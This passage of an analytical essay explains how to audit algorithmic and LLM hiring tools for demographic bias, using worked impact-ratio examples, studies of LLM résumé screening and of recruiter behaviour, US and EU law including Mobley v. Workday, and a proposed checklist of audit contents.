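A 3-percentage-point gap in interview rates satisfies the four-fifths rule if about half the candidates get an interview (47% of one group and 50% of the other), but not if only about a tenth do (7% and 10%).

Gao and colleagues describe their results as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from 2023, which is weak evidence for a trend. Their results also conflict with Gaebler and colleagues' earlier finding that GPT-3.5 favoured minority candidates. Gaebler and colleagues may have used a different version of GPT-3.5. They also gave it full applications instead of short profiles and asked for a rating instead of a yes-or-no answer. Any of these differences could explain the conflict.

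The gaps can be much larger when the task is more realistic. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added company names, descriptions of company culture, and instructions such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. Simple instructions to avoid bias, which had worked in simpler tests, no longer removed the gaps. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models also favoured women when the instructions and résumés were in Japanese.

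But the direction of the difference can depend on what the model is asked to produce. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate a salary for each of 2,484 résumés, in 12 versions that differed by sex and ethnic group. They ran each model in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior HR expert. In both roles, every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

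Some of that gap came from wording, because the male versions also included descriptions such as "decisive" and the female versions descriptions such as "empathetic". In a smaller test with identical descriptions, male names, titles and pronouns still raised the estimate for three of four models in the recruiter role, but for only one of four in the expert role. A tool might therefore recommend women more often and still suggest paying them less, so an auditor should test every output that employers see.

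Audit results can also depend on whether the auditor asks a model to rate applicants or rank them. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. They found the same advantage in ratings, at about half the size. For hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the benchmark's.

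Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic difference measured. The models also identified obvious tests almost every time, and they always rated two applications equally when only race differed. An auditor should therefore randomise the order of candidates and put the two versions of an application in separate requests, each among ordinary applications.

These studies tested general-purpose models with the researchers' own instructions. A vendor's tool has its own instructions, method of turning the model's answer into a score, and cut-off, so the vendor can't cite any of these results as evidence about its product. The vendor also needs to repeat its tests whenever it switches to a new model.

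### Splitting the gap by stage

The first three tests stop at the algorithm's output. To find out what happens to applicants overall, an auditor can calculate each group's pass rate at every stage, counting only the people who reached that stage.

For example, an employer invites 10,000 men and 10,000 women to take an assessment:

| Stage | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the test | 7,500 of 10,000 (75%) | 6,900 of 10,000 (69%) | 0.92 |
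| Get a recommendation | 3,750 of 7,500 (50%) | 3,036 of 6,900 (44%) | 0.88 |
| Recruiter chooses them | 750 of 3,750 (20%) | 577 of 3,036 (19%) | 0.95 |
| Whole process | 750 of 10,000 (7.5%) | 577 of 10,000 (5.8%) | 0.77 |

Multiplying the stage ratios gives an overall ratio of 0.77 (0.92 × 0.88 × 0.95), so the whole process fails the four-fifths rule even though every stage satisfies it. The vendor could truthfully report a ratio of 0.88 for its algorithm, and the employer 0.95 for its recruiters.

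An auditor can divide the gap among the steps by comparing the logarithms of their ratios. By that measure, the recommendation accounts for about half the gap, completion for about a third, and the recruiter's choice for about a fifth. Raising the recommendation ratio from 0.88 to 0.92 would be enough to bring the ratio for the whole process up to 0.80.

This calculation works only if the auditor compares the same two groups at every stage. A standard impact ratio instead compares each group with whichever group did best at that stage, so the comparison group may change and the ratios may no longer multiply to the overall figure. The auditor also needs data from both companies, because the vendor usually knows who finished the test and got a recommendation, while the employer knows who received the link and who got the job.

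Even with complete data, the stage with the lowest ratio may not be the one that treats people unfairly. If an algorithm scores women lower than equally qualified men, the women who get through may be stronger candidates than the men. In that case, a recruiter who picks men and women at equal rates has a ratio of 1, even though judging them on merit would have meant picking women at a higher rate.

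### What recruiters do with recommendations

Bursell and Roumbanis (2024), in *After the algorithms*, studied one of Sweden's largest food retailers as it moved from traditional to algorithmic hiring. Applicants filled in a questionnaire about the job's requirements and took a personality test, and some also took a problem-solving test. An algorithm then gave recruiters a list of qualified candidates. Bursell and Roumbanis compared the company's employment records and job applications under the two systems and found that algorithmic hiring reduced diversity, mainly because of how people used the algorithm rather than any bias in the algorithm itself.

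In Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*, Bursell says that people with non-European-sounding names had test results as good as other applicants' and made up a proportionate share of the algorithm's list. An audit of that list could have found nothing wrong. But recruiters then rejected a disproportionate number of these applicants, though they invited women in proportion to their numbers. When recruiters ran the whole process themselves, the result was more diverse. The data can't show why, but Bursell suggests that recruiters may have their own ways of creating diversity when they control every stage.

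At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters made the gap between women and men smaller. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. For each job, an algorithm recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could check this list or skip it and search for themselves. The table compares the share of women in the database who reached each stage with the share of men who did.

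| Candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the algorithm's list, as many as the recruiter contacted | 0.70 |
| People whom recruiters contacted after skipping the list | 0.81 |
| People whom recruiters contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| People whom recruiters found by searching after checking the list | 0.88 |
| Everyone whom recruiters contacted after checking the list | 0.85 |

Recruiters narrowed the gap when they chose whom to contact. The ratio was 0.65 among people whose entries they viewed on the algorithm's list and 0.79 among those they contacted, so they contacted the women they had viewed at about 1.2 times the rate for men.

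Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the algorithm together produce the fairest lists. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that recruiters improved on the algorithm's list, because recruiters chose which jobs to check, often based on the job's difficulty and industry. The algorithm's own ratio was already slightly higher for the jobs they checked (0.71) than for all jobs (0.70). The ratios also compare women and men in the whole database, so part of the gap may reflect which occupations were hiring.

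Jobindex's search results hid names, photos and gender. If recruiters in Sweden could see names, that might help explain why they widened a gap while recruiters in Denmark narrowed one. But the two studies also looked at different groups and kinds of jobs.

In an experiment, researchers can control what people see. In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) asked 142 people in Europe to shortlist candidates for a series of jobs, choosing one or three from lists of 10 or 20. The researchers ranked the candidates by fitness for the job, in favour of Europeans, or in favour of non-Europeans. The ratio compares how often participants shortlisted non-European candidates with how often they shortlisted European ones, and comes from the published average disparities.

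| Ranking | All conditions | Conditions where order mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| By fitness | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Favours Europeans | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Favours non-Europeans | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Participants followed the ranking to some extent. They made only 18% of their choices from the bottom half of the list when candidates differed a lot in fitness, compared with 31% when candidates were similar. Telling participants that an AI had selected the candidates made no significant difference. Europeans had a large advantage when they were ranked at the top, but non-Europeans ranked at the top only drew level with Europeans. A vendor that balances its ranking therefore can't assume that the shortlist will be balanced.

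Participants shortlisted 18% of the non-Europeans whose names were the only sign of their background, about the same as for Europeans (17%). They shortlisted 12% of recent migrants with foreign employers and universities. Some of that drop may come from wording. The researchers gave these migrants less common terms for their jobs and degrees, and raters who couldn't see names or organisations also scored them slightly lower. The participants were paid online workers, not recruiters, so the exact ratios may not carry over to real hiring.

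People can also follow biased advice. *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment listed in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), concluded that biased recommendations from language models altered people's hiring decisions. Kaya and Bogers describe a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when using a high-quality AI, apparently because they put in less effort.

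Letting recruiters overrule an algorithm doesn't necessarily improve the outcome either. Human Resources Online's *When algorithms outdo recruiters in hiring success rates* reports on an older study of more than 300,000 hires at 15 companies, mostly in low-skill service jobs. The study found that managers' own picks didn't stay in the job as long as the people a job test recommended. It didn't compare demographic groups.

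A January seminar abstract from LISER (2026), a research institute in Luxembourg, reports that human reviewers were significantly less likely to shortlist migrants than natives with similar characteristics. The size of this penalty varied widely between reviewers. Adding an AI system expanded the shortlist and raised interview and hiring rates for both groups.

The research described in that abstract is continuing with experiments that randomly vary whether employers can see the algorithm's recommendation. An employer could do the same by hiding the recommendation for a random half of the applicants. If recruiters choose women at 0.95 times the men's rate without the recommendation and at 0.80 times with it, and the difference is too large to be chance, then showing the recommendation caused the difference.

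## Who must audit, and who answers for what an audit missed?

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against job discrimination, doesn't require employers to run any of these tests. But it holds them responsible for demographic gaps they can't justify, and an employer that never tested its recommendation step may have little evidence to defend itself.

This kind of liability goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school education and a pass on a general intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to job performance, and both had a disparate impact on Black workers. The Supreme Court ruled that such requirements could be illegal even without intent to discriminate. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a case that reaches trial now has three steps. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title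 VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out these steps, then argues for a narrower reading of each.

### Three steps in court

Suppose Ana sues the insurance company. She first has to show that a particular practice, such as the sales algorithm with its cut-off, causes a gap between men and women. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 men and 77 of 1,000 women passed for the sales job. The impact ratio is below 0.8, but the gap isn't quite statistically significant (z = 1.8). If four insurers used the same model with the same results, z would be 3.6, but only the vendor has the data from all four. A vendor audit would help Ana if it gave results for each model, but not if it combined the sales and accounts jobs, because the combined ratio would be 1.

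Ana can challenge the algorithm even if the company ends up hiring many women. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of White candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the White ones. The Supreme Court ruled that these promotion rates were no defence to a claim by Black candidates who had failed the test.

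If Ana proves the gap, the company has to show that the algorithm is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". A report on group differences doesn't help with this, because it contains no evidence about job performance. A general study of the questionnaire may not be enough either. The company would want evidence that its own weighting, 0.8 for assertiveness and 0.2 for planning, identifies people who sell more insurance.

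Ana can still win if the company refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap. She could propose equal weights, which would remove the gap in this example. Suppose a study of 200 salespeople finds that scores correlate with sales at 0.30 under the company's weighting and 0.29 under equal weights. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 0.17 to 0.42, so the study is far too small to show which weighting is better. The outcome may then depend on how much proof the court expects from Ana.

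A vendor that tries many models before releasing one, as pymetrics did, may already have a list of such alternatives. An employer could use those records as evidence that it chose the fairest model available, or an applicant could use them as evidence that a fairer one was available.

### How far the federal government has withdrawn

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to end federal reliance on disparate impact "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). A president can't amend Title VII by telling agencies which cases to pursue.

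The Office of Legal Counsel went further on 9 June 2026. It concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII was unconstitutional, and it proposed a stricter version of the law that would make all three steps harder for Ana:

- **The gap:** she would need specific facts from the outset showing that the algorithm itself, and not something else, caused the gap.
- **The justification:** courts would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related. Only a practice with "no plausible job-relatedness" could create liability.
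- **The alternative:** she would have to prove that it works equally well and costs no more. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, she would lose.

With correlations of 0.30 and 0.29 from 200 people, Ana would almost certainly fail at the last step.

The opinion's main argument is that fear of lawsuits pushes employers into race-based decisions. Its leading example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had broken the law because it had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

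This is a problem for anyone who acts on an audit because, according to the opinion, even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that reasoning, a vendor that discards models until one satisfies the four-fifths rule could be discriminating against the groups that the discarded models favoured. But the *Ricci* majority also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. A vendor therefore takes less legal risk by comparing models before anyone applies than by changing the results afterwards. Title VII separately forbids adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex.

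Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a rebuttal published on 1 July by a group of former EEOC leaders. They argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They also object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and that it would let employers use AI tools without checking them against the requirements of the job. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair and one of the group, makes a similar case in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), where she calls civil rights law one of the few existing ways to hold automated hiring systems to account.

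The former officials have the better argument on the second step. The statute requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, which is hard to reconcile with presuming that it is. The opinion has more support on the other two steps, since the statute already requires the applicant to identify the practice and the alternative. Courts don't have to follow the opinion, but employers will probably cite it in their defence.

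### Do the Uniform Guidelines still stand?

On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2-1 to rescind the selection standards in the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The rescission may not have taken effect immediately, since its target date was January 2027 when the law firm Ogletree Deakins reviewed the agency's plans in July. At that time, the Guidelines' recordkeeping requirements were being handled in a separate process that still needed public comment.

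Three other federal bodies adopted the Guidelines in 1978, and according to the EEOC's plan, its rescission would not affect how other agencies apply them. But the Justice Department, one of the three, now considers the Guidelines unlawful. OPM, the successor to another, has removed them from its rules for federal hiring, though it still requires employment practices to be job-related and based on a sound job analysis.

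On the same day, the EEOC also voted to stop collecting yearly figures on the race, ethnicity and sex of large companies' workers (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). Those figures covered employees, not applicants, so they could not have revealed a gap in a recommendation algorithm, but they helped the agency decide which companies to examine more closely.

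Neither vote changes Title VII. The EEOC says it can issue binding rules under that law only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, so the four-fifths rule was always guidance. Applicants can still sue, and states can still enforce their own laws. But employers lose an officially approved way to prove that a test is job-related, as Ogletree Deakins points out. Courts may or may not continue to treat the old validation standards as persuasive.

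The firm advises employers to keep their validation records and to continue analysing their data under attorney-client privilege, which helps keep the results from opponents in a lawsuit. This is sensible for an employer that expects to be sued, but if many employers do it, they may test as much as before and publish less.

### Mobley v. Workday

Private lawsuits matter more when federal agencies withdraw, and the most important one is against a vendor. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. He alleged that companies using the software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes.

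Workday wasn't the employer for any of these jobs, so Mobley needed another basis for holding it liable. Federal discrimination law also covers an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could count as an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had handed its software the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. She dismissed a separate claim that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

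In her next major ruling on the vendor's liability, on 22 June 2026, Lin held that Workday could be liable under California law because it allegedly ran the screening from its headquarters there (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday had argued that California's discrimination laws didn't protect applicants outside the state who sought jobs elsewhere. At a hearing, Lin had called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every other state and country instead (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

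Lin also allowed a claim that the software picks up on signs of disability, such as gaps in employment history. This claim concerns the recommendation step, because a CV may show a gap accurately and the alleged harm comes from what an algorithm does with it. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, but the claims about Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain.

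None of these rulings found that Workday's tools discriminate. At this stage a judge mostly asks whether the allegations, if true, would break the law. Mobley and the others still have to prove that the software, rather than the employers' own settings or recruiters, produced a gap. The best-known number in the case, the roughly 1.1 billion rejected applications mentioned in court filings, counts applications rather than people and doesn't show how many of them an algorithm rejected.

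Workday denies wrongdoing. It told Sellers that its technology looks only at qualifications, not protected traits, and that it tests its products rigorously. Ignoring protected traits is a weak defence to disparate impact, since the pymetrics models didn't use race either. The testing could matter a great deal, depending on whether Workday tested for each job and employer or pooled the results.

The June opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel may not help Workday much, because it explicitly leaves out age claims, which are the claims other applicants have joined. Companies already have an easier defence against age claims, since age discrimination law lets them justify a gap by pointing to a reasonable factor other than age.

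### Kistler v. Eightfold, and claims about fairness

The applicants in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* argue that Eightfold's candidate scores are consumer reports, the legal category that includes credit reports and background checks. If so, Eightfold would have duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. This argument does not require the applicants to prove a gap between groups. In *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, Mills (2026) wrote in October that the case was still testing whether the scores are consumer reports.

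If the applicants win, an employer would need permission from someone like Ana before obtaining a report on her, and would have to give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. She could dispute errors, and the vendor would have to follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. A central question is whether Eightfold assembles information about people for employers, as a background-check company does, or only processes what employers already have.

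These rights would cover the recommendation step, since the report would include the score. But they wouldn't require anyone to compare men with women. Ana's fit score of 46 could contain no errors and still come from weights that put women at a disadvantage. The greater benefit might be indirect, because applicants who can see their scores can compare them and find out whether they have a case.

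A vendor can also face complaints or enforcement action over what it claims about its audits. In May 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union alleged in a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that the vendor Aon had deceptively marketed its hiring assessments as "bias free". In December 2024 the FTC took action against IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, alleging that it lacked the evidence to advertise its product as free of gender and racial bias. The same need for evidence would apply to a hiring vendor that tested its questionnaires and then advertised its recommendations as fair.

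### What California, Colorado and the EU ask for

New York City requires a bias audit with specified calculations. California, Colorado and the European Union take different approaches, and none of the three sets a minimum impact ratio.

California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring have applied since October 2025. They don't require employers to test for bias, but a judge can consider whether an employer did, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. An old audit of the questionnaires alone should therefore count for less than a recent audit of the recommendations. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years. A vendor that screens applicants on an employer's behalf can count as the employer's agent.

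Colorado's 2024 AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, was more demanding. As passed, it required both developers and employers to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also required developers to describe how they had evaluated the system, and most employers to assess its impact every year. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026 to give themselves time to reconsider it, so the 2024 text is more useful as a model for dividing duties than as a guide to employers' current obligations.

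The EU's AI Act (2024) classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It places most of the duties on the vendor, which must examine its data for bias, test the system and document the results. The vendor can usually certify its own compliance without an outside auditor. The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign someone competent to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. These requirements were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

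| | Vendor's duty to test | Employer's duty to test | Does it reach the recommendation step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | None | None, but it may have to justify a gap | Yes, if an applicant challenges that step |
| California | None | None, but testing counts as evidence | Yes, if the output helps someone decide |
| Colorado, as passed in 2024 | Reasonable care, and a description of its evaluation | Reasonable care, and a yearly assessment | Yes, if the output is a substantial factor in the decision |
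| EU AI Act | Testing and documentation | Monitoring in use | Yes, if the scoring software counts as AI |

The condition in the last row could exclude some products. The Act isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people. A fit score that averages the traits an employer has selected may fall outside the Act, as it seems to fall outside New York's law.

Under the AI Act, an employer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the vendor's duties, but a change the vendor planned for in its original assessment doesn't count as substantial. A vendor whose product lets employers build their own models has presumably planned for that, so it would remain responsible for a system with billions of possible settings, most of which nobody has tested.

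### Should the duty fall on the vendor or the employer?

The vendor is usually better able to run the tests than its clients are. It has the stored answers and the models, and it often has enough applicants to detect a gap that no single client could see. A vendor that fixes a faulty model fixes it for every client. If only employers are liable, a vendor has less reason to look for problems that its clients can't detect.

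The argument for holding the employer responsible is that it makes the hiring decision. It chooses the job model and the cut-off, recruits the applicants, and tells recruiters how to use the result. It also has the performance data needed to show that a score is job-related. If the vendor alone were liable, an employer could set a cut-off the vendor had warned against and leave the vendor to answer for it. US law already puts the main responsibility on employers. A lawyer quoted by Sellers advises employers to screen vendors carefully, even those that advertise their products as free of bias.

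Assigning each duty to whoever controls the relevant setting makes more sense than making one company responsible for everything. The earlier tool's impact ratio for women fell from 0.84 to 0.69 at a higher cut-off. Suppose an employer chose that cut-off after the vendor had tested the tool at the lower one. If the vendor had published the ratio at the higher cut-off, the employer should answer for the choice. If the vendor had published only the 0.84, it should share the blame, because it had the scores and could have calculated the other ratio.

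## What should a detailed fairness audit contain?

When a vendor publishes only one ratio at one cut-off, its clients have to guess the other results. A detailed audit would examine one version of a product in one job, from the invitation to the recruiter's decision, and then do the same for every other job with enough applicants. Employers could include the following list in their contracts with vendors, and researchers could use it to plan studies.

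| Item | What to report | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | Version and release date of the questionnaire and the algorithm; traits, weights and cut-offs; which of these the employer can change | Is this the product the employer uses? |
| Sample | Employers, countries and dates; whether the people were real applicants; how many have no recorded sex, race, age or disability status | Whom do the results describe? |
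| Counts | People in each group and combination of groups, at every stage | Are there enough people to tell? |
| Average gaps | Average, standard deviation and d for every scale and for the fit score | Does the algorithm widen the gaps in the questionnaire? |
| Pass rates | Rates and impact ratios at every cut-off in use, and for the recruiter's decision | Who gets through? |
| Jobs | All of these results for each job, next to the pooled figure | Does the average hide a bad result? |
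| Uncertainty | A confidence interval for every gap, and the number of comparisons | Could the gap be due to chance? |
| Validity and item checks | Reliability, prediction of job performance in each group, and questions that work differently between groups | Do equal scores mean the same thing? |
| People without an ordinary score | How many never start, quit, can't be scored or ask for an adjustment, and what happens to them | Whom do the averages leave out? |
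| Alternatives | Every model that the vendor or employer compared, with its validity and ratios | Was a fairer model available? |
| Monitoring | How often someone repeats the tests, what result triggers action, who is responsible, and past alarms | Are the results still true? |

### Details that are easy to leave vague

A detailed audit should state the tool's settings and the test dates, because a reader can't interpret the ratios without them. In November 2024, BABL AI audited AI Ranking, a tool from the vendor Gem, and the software company Okta has posted the audit on its careers site. The tool uses a large language model to score résumés against criteria that the recruiter defines, and the recruiter can also change the weights. Gem ran the tests with the default weights only. If an employer doubles the weight on years of experience, the audit has no results for that configuration.

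The applications in the Gem audit date from December 2018 to September 2024. BABL AI checks whether the data is within one year of the test, and Gem passed, perhaps because BABL AI looked only at the end of the period. Data from nearly six years may be a poor guide to this year's applicants, so an auditor should at least show the latest 12 months separately.

The public version also has no confidence intervals or significance tests, although it gives enough numbers to calculate them. Women scored above the median at 0.93 times the men's rate. That is well above 0.8, but with 7,903 men and 3,946 women, chance would rarely produce such a gap (z = 3.8). Black applicants had a ratio of 0.87 compared with people of two or more races, but that group had only 322 people and the gap isn't significant (z = 1.8). The gap between Black applicants and the 8,438 Asian applicants is significant (z = 2.5),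 even though Asian applicants had almost the same scoring rate as the group of 322. An auditor should therefore compare each group with the largest group as well as with the one that has the highest scoring rate.

This audit omits the impact ratio for Black women because they made up less than 2% of the sample. But the sample's 124 Black women were enough for a rough estimate of 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.08.

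For applicants who need an adjustment, a count is often more informative than a ratio. Suppose 60 of 5,000 applicants ask for extra time or a version that works with a screen reader. That is too few for a useful impact ratio, but the auditor can report that 45 of them got what they asked for, after a typical wait of nine days, and that 12 gave up waiting. If the employer stopped taking applications after seven days, the nine-day wait is a more serious problem than a slightly lower average score.

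Monitoring needs a rule, set in advance, for responding to alarms. A vendor that tests a perfectly fair model every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it ignores alarms because they are usually false, the testing is useless. One solution is to repeat the test on the next month's applicants, withdraw the model if the gap reappears, and publish both results.

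### A worked example for one job

Suppose the insurance company wants an audit of its sales job, with the same weights as before (0.8 for assertiveness and 0.2 for planning). The software labels applicants with a fit score of at least 60 "recommended" and those with at least 75 "strongly recommended". A full audit would have similar tables for race, age, disability and combinations of groups. A positive d means that men scored higher, and the ratios divide the women's rate by the men's.

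| Stage | Men | Women | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 5,000 | 5,000 | | |
| Finished the assessment | 4,100 (82.0%) | 3,900 (78.0%) | ratio 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Got a score, of those who finished | 4,000 (97.6%) | 3,800 (97.4%) | ratio 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| **Questionnaire:** assertiveness, average (SD) | 52 (20) | 48 (20) | d = 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| **Questionnaire:** planning, average (SD) | 54 (20) | 56 (20) | d = −0.10 | −0.14 to −0.06 |
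| **Fit score,** average (SD) | 52.4 (16.5) | 49.6 (16.5) | d = 0.17 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| **Tier:** recommended or higher | 1,290 of 4,000 (32.3%) | 1,004 of 3,800 (26.4%) | ratio 0.82 | 0.76 to 0.88 |
| **Tier:** strongly recommended | 341 of 4,000 (8.5%) | 235 of 3,800 (6.2%) | ratio 0.73 | 0.62 to 0.85 |
| **Recruiter:** opened an application that had no recommendation | 54 of 2,710 (2.0%) | 56 of 2,796 (2.0%) | ratio 1.01 | 0.69 to 1.46 |
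| **Recruiter:** interviewed a recommended applicant | 400 of 1,290 (31.0%) | 292 of 1,004 (29.1%) | ratio 0.94 | 0.83 to 1.06 |
| Whole process, from invitation to interview | 400 of 5,000 (8.0%) | 292 of 5,000 (5.8%) | ratio 0.73 | 0.63 to 0.84 |

A report on the questionnaire alone would include two score gaps, neither larger than Cohen's benchmark for a small effect. The ratio for "recommended" is just above 0.8, but its interval extends down to 0.76, so the auditor shouldn't present it as a clear pass. The ratio for the top tier is 0.73, which matters more if recruiters start with that tier.

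All the interviews went to people with a recommendation, and recruiters opened only 2% of the other applications. The software in effect rejected the rest, regardless of the company's policy on human judgement. The auditor should also explain why 200 people finished the assessment without getting a score. Some may have encountered a technical fault, and others may have taken a different assessment because of a disability.

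The list of alternatives for this job would include weighting the two traits equally. If the traits are unrelated, equal weights reduce the d of the fit score to 0.07. If the cut-off is set so that the same share of men pass as before, the ratio for women rises from 0.82 to 0.92. The audit should also give the validity of both versions, so that the reader can tell what the company would lose by switching.

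### How existing frameworks compare

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes the method behind the Gem audit, called a criterion audit. An independent auditor checks whether a system meets each condition on a published list based on a law or standard. All six authors worked for BABL AI. They borrowed the approach from financial auditing, where a company prepares its own accounts and an outsider checks them. The auditor learns how the tool works, reads the documents the company submits, tests whether they are true (for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation), and publishes an opinion.

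New York's rules require only the ratios, but Lam and colleagues added two conditions. The company must have someone responsible for bias who can influence the product, and it must have assessed the risks. The risk assessment can change what the auditor measures. For example, if it finds that recruiters mostly contact people on the first page of results, the auditor should ask whether the impact ratio accounts for this. The company must also list every setting the employer can change and justify the defaults.

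A "pass" in a criterion audit is easy to misread, because a tool can pass with a ratio below 0.8 if the company has a good explanation for why the group is at a disadvantage. The criteria require an estimate of uncertainty, but the public version of the Gem audit doesn't include one. They don't require significance tests for tools that New York audits by scoring rate, so the Gem audit has none.

Psychologists' guidance is stronger on whether a test works. Under SIOP's five criteria, AI-based assessments should be documented and produce scores that are fair, related to the job, consistent and predictive of performance. In May 2026, SIOP announced that its foundation and the CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources, had released a joint guide for employers. This appears to be the CHRO Association's *How to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence (AI) Based Employment Tools from Vendors*,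 which has 13 questions to ask a vendor and a list of warning signs. It warns that vendors may show only their most successful studies, and that a test with no group differences may simply be a bad test.

In its guide, the CHRO Association tells employers to require a validity study in their own organisation. This is good advice for a company that hires thousands of people. With only 100 hires, a correlation of 0.30 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.47, so a smaller employer would have to combine its data with data from similar employers. The guide's question about gender and race concerns average scores, so a vendor could answer it fully without giving a pass rate at any cut-off.

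The older *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* are also being revised. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), one of the three bodies behind the Standards, said in its June *President's Message* (2026) that the revision was on track for public comment in early autumn.

The oldest framework, the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, comes closest to the specification on the recommendation step. Under its documentation rules, an employer whose hiring process has an adverse impact should have evidence of validity on file. If that evidence is a study of job performance, the report should give each group's average score and spread, the weight of each part, the validity of the weighted total, how the employer chose the cut-off, and the alternatives it investigated. Employers should also keep impact figures for each job.

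But these records are for enforcement agencies, not the public, and they don't cover age or disability. An auditor can still use the list but shouldn't present it as the EEOC's current policy, because the agency has voted to rescind its selection standards.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has had wider access to vendors than most auditors can get. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports on voluntary audits of companies between August 2023 and May 2024. The auditors read policies and design documents, interviewed staff and made 296 recommendations. The companies fully accepted 97% of them and partly accepted the rest.

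The ICO checked whether vendors tested for bias, and many did, often with the four-fifths rule. Some makers of game-based tests compared demographic groups' scores after every recruitment campaign. One vendor had launched a tool without formally testing its accuracy, reasoning that it was "at least better than random". Another vendor's only bias test was an external one that used artificial data. The published findings on fairness contain no impact ratios and don't name the companies, so an employer can't use them to choose a vendor. The audits also didn't cover generative AI or video tools that try to detect emotion.

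In March 2026 the ICO reported on employers in *Recruitment rewired*, which is based on voluntary engagement with more than 30 of them and is "not an audit or investigation", according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) recounts that many were making automated decisions without acknowledging it. Most believed that their tools only supported human decisions. An audit can test that belief by counting how often recruiters open applications that the software didn't recommend, as in the worked example. The result has legal consequences because, since February 2026, UK employers have had more freedom to automate such decisions but must provide safeguards and a way to challenge them.

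| | Lam and colleagues | CHRO Association | Uniform Guidelines | ICO, 2024 audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings and weights | Yes | No | Yes | Design documents |
| Average gaps | No | Yes | Yes | Some vendors' own tests |
| Pass rates | Yes | No | Yes | Whether the vendor tests them |
| Separate results for each job | No | No | Yes | No |
| Validity | No | Yes | Yes, if there is adverse impact | Accuracy |
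| Adjustments for disability | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fairer alternatives | No | No | Yes | No |
| Public results | Yes | No | No | Summary without names |

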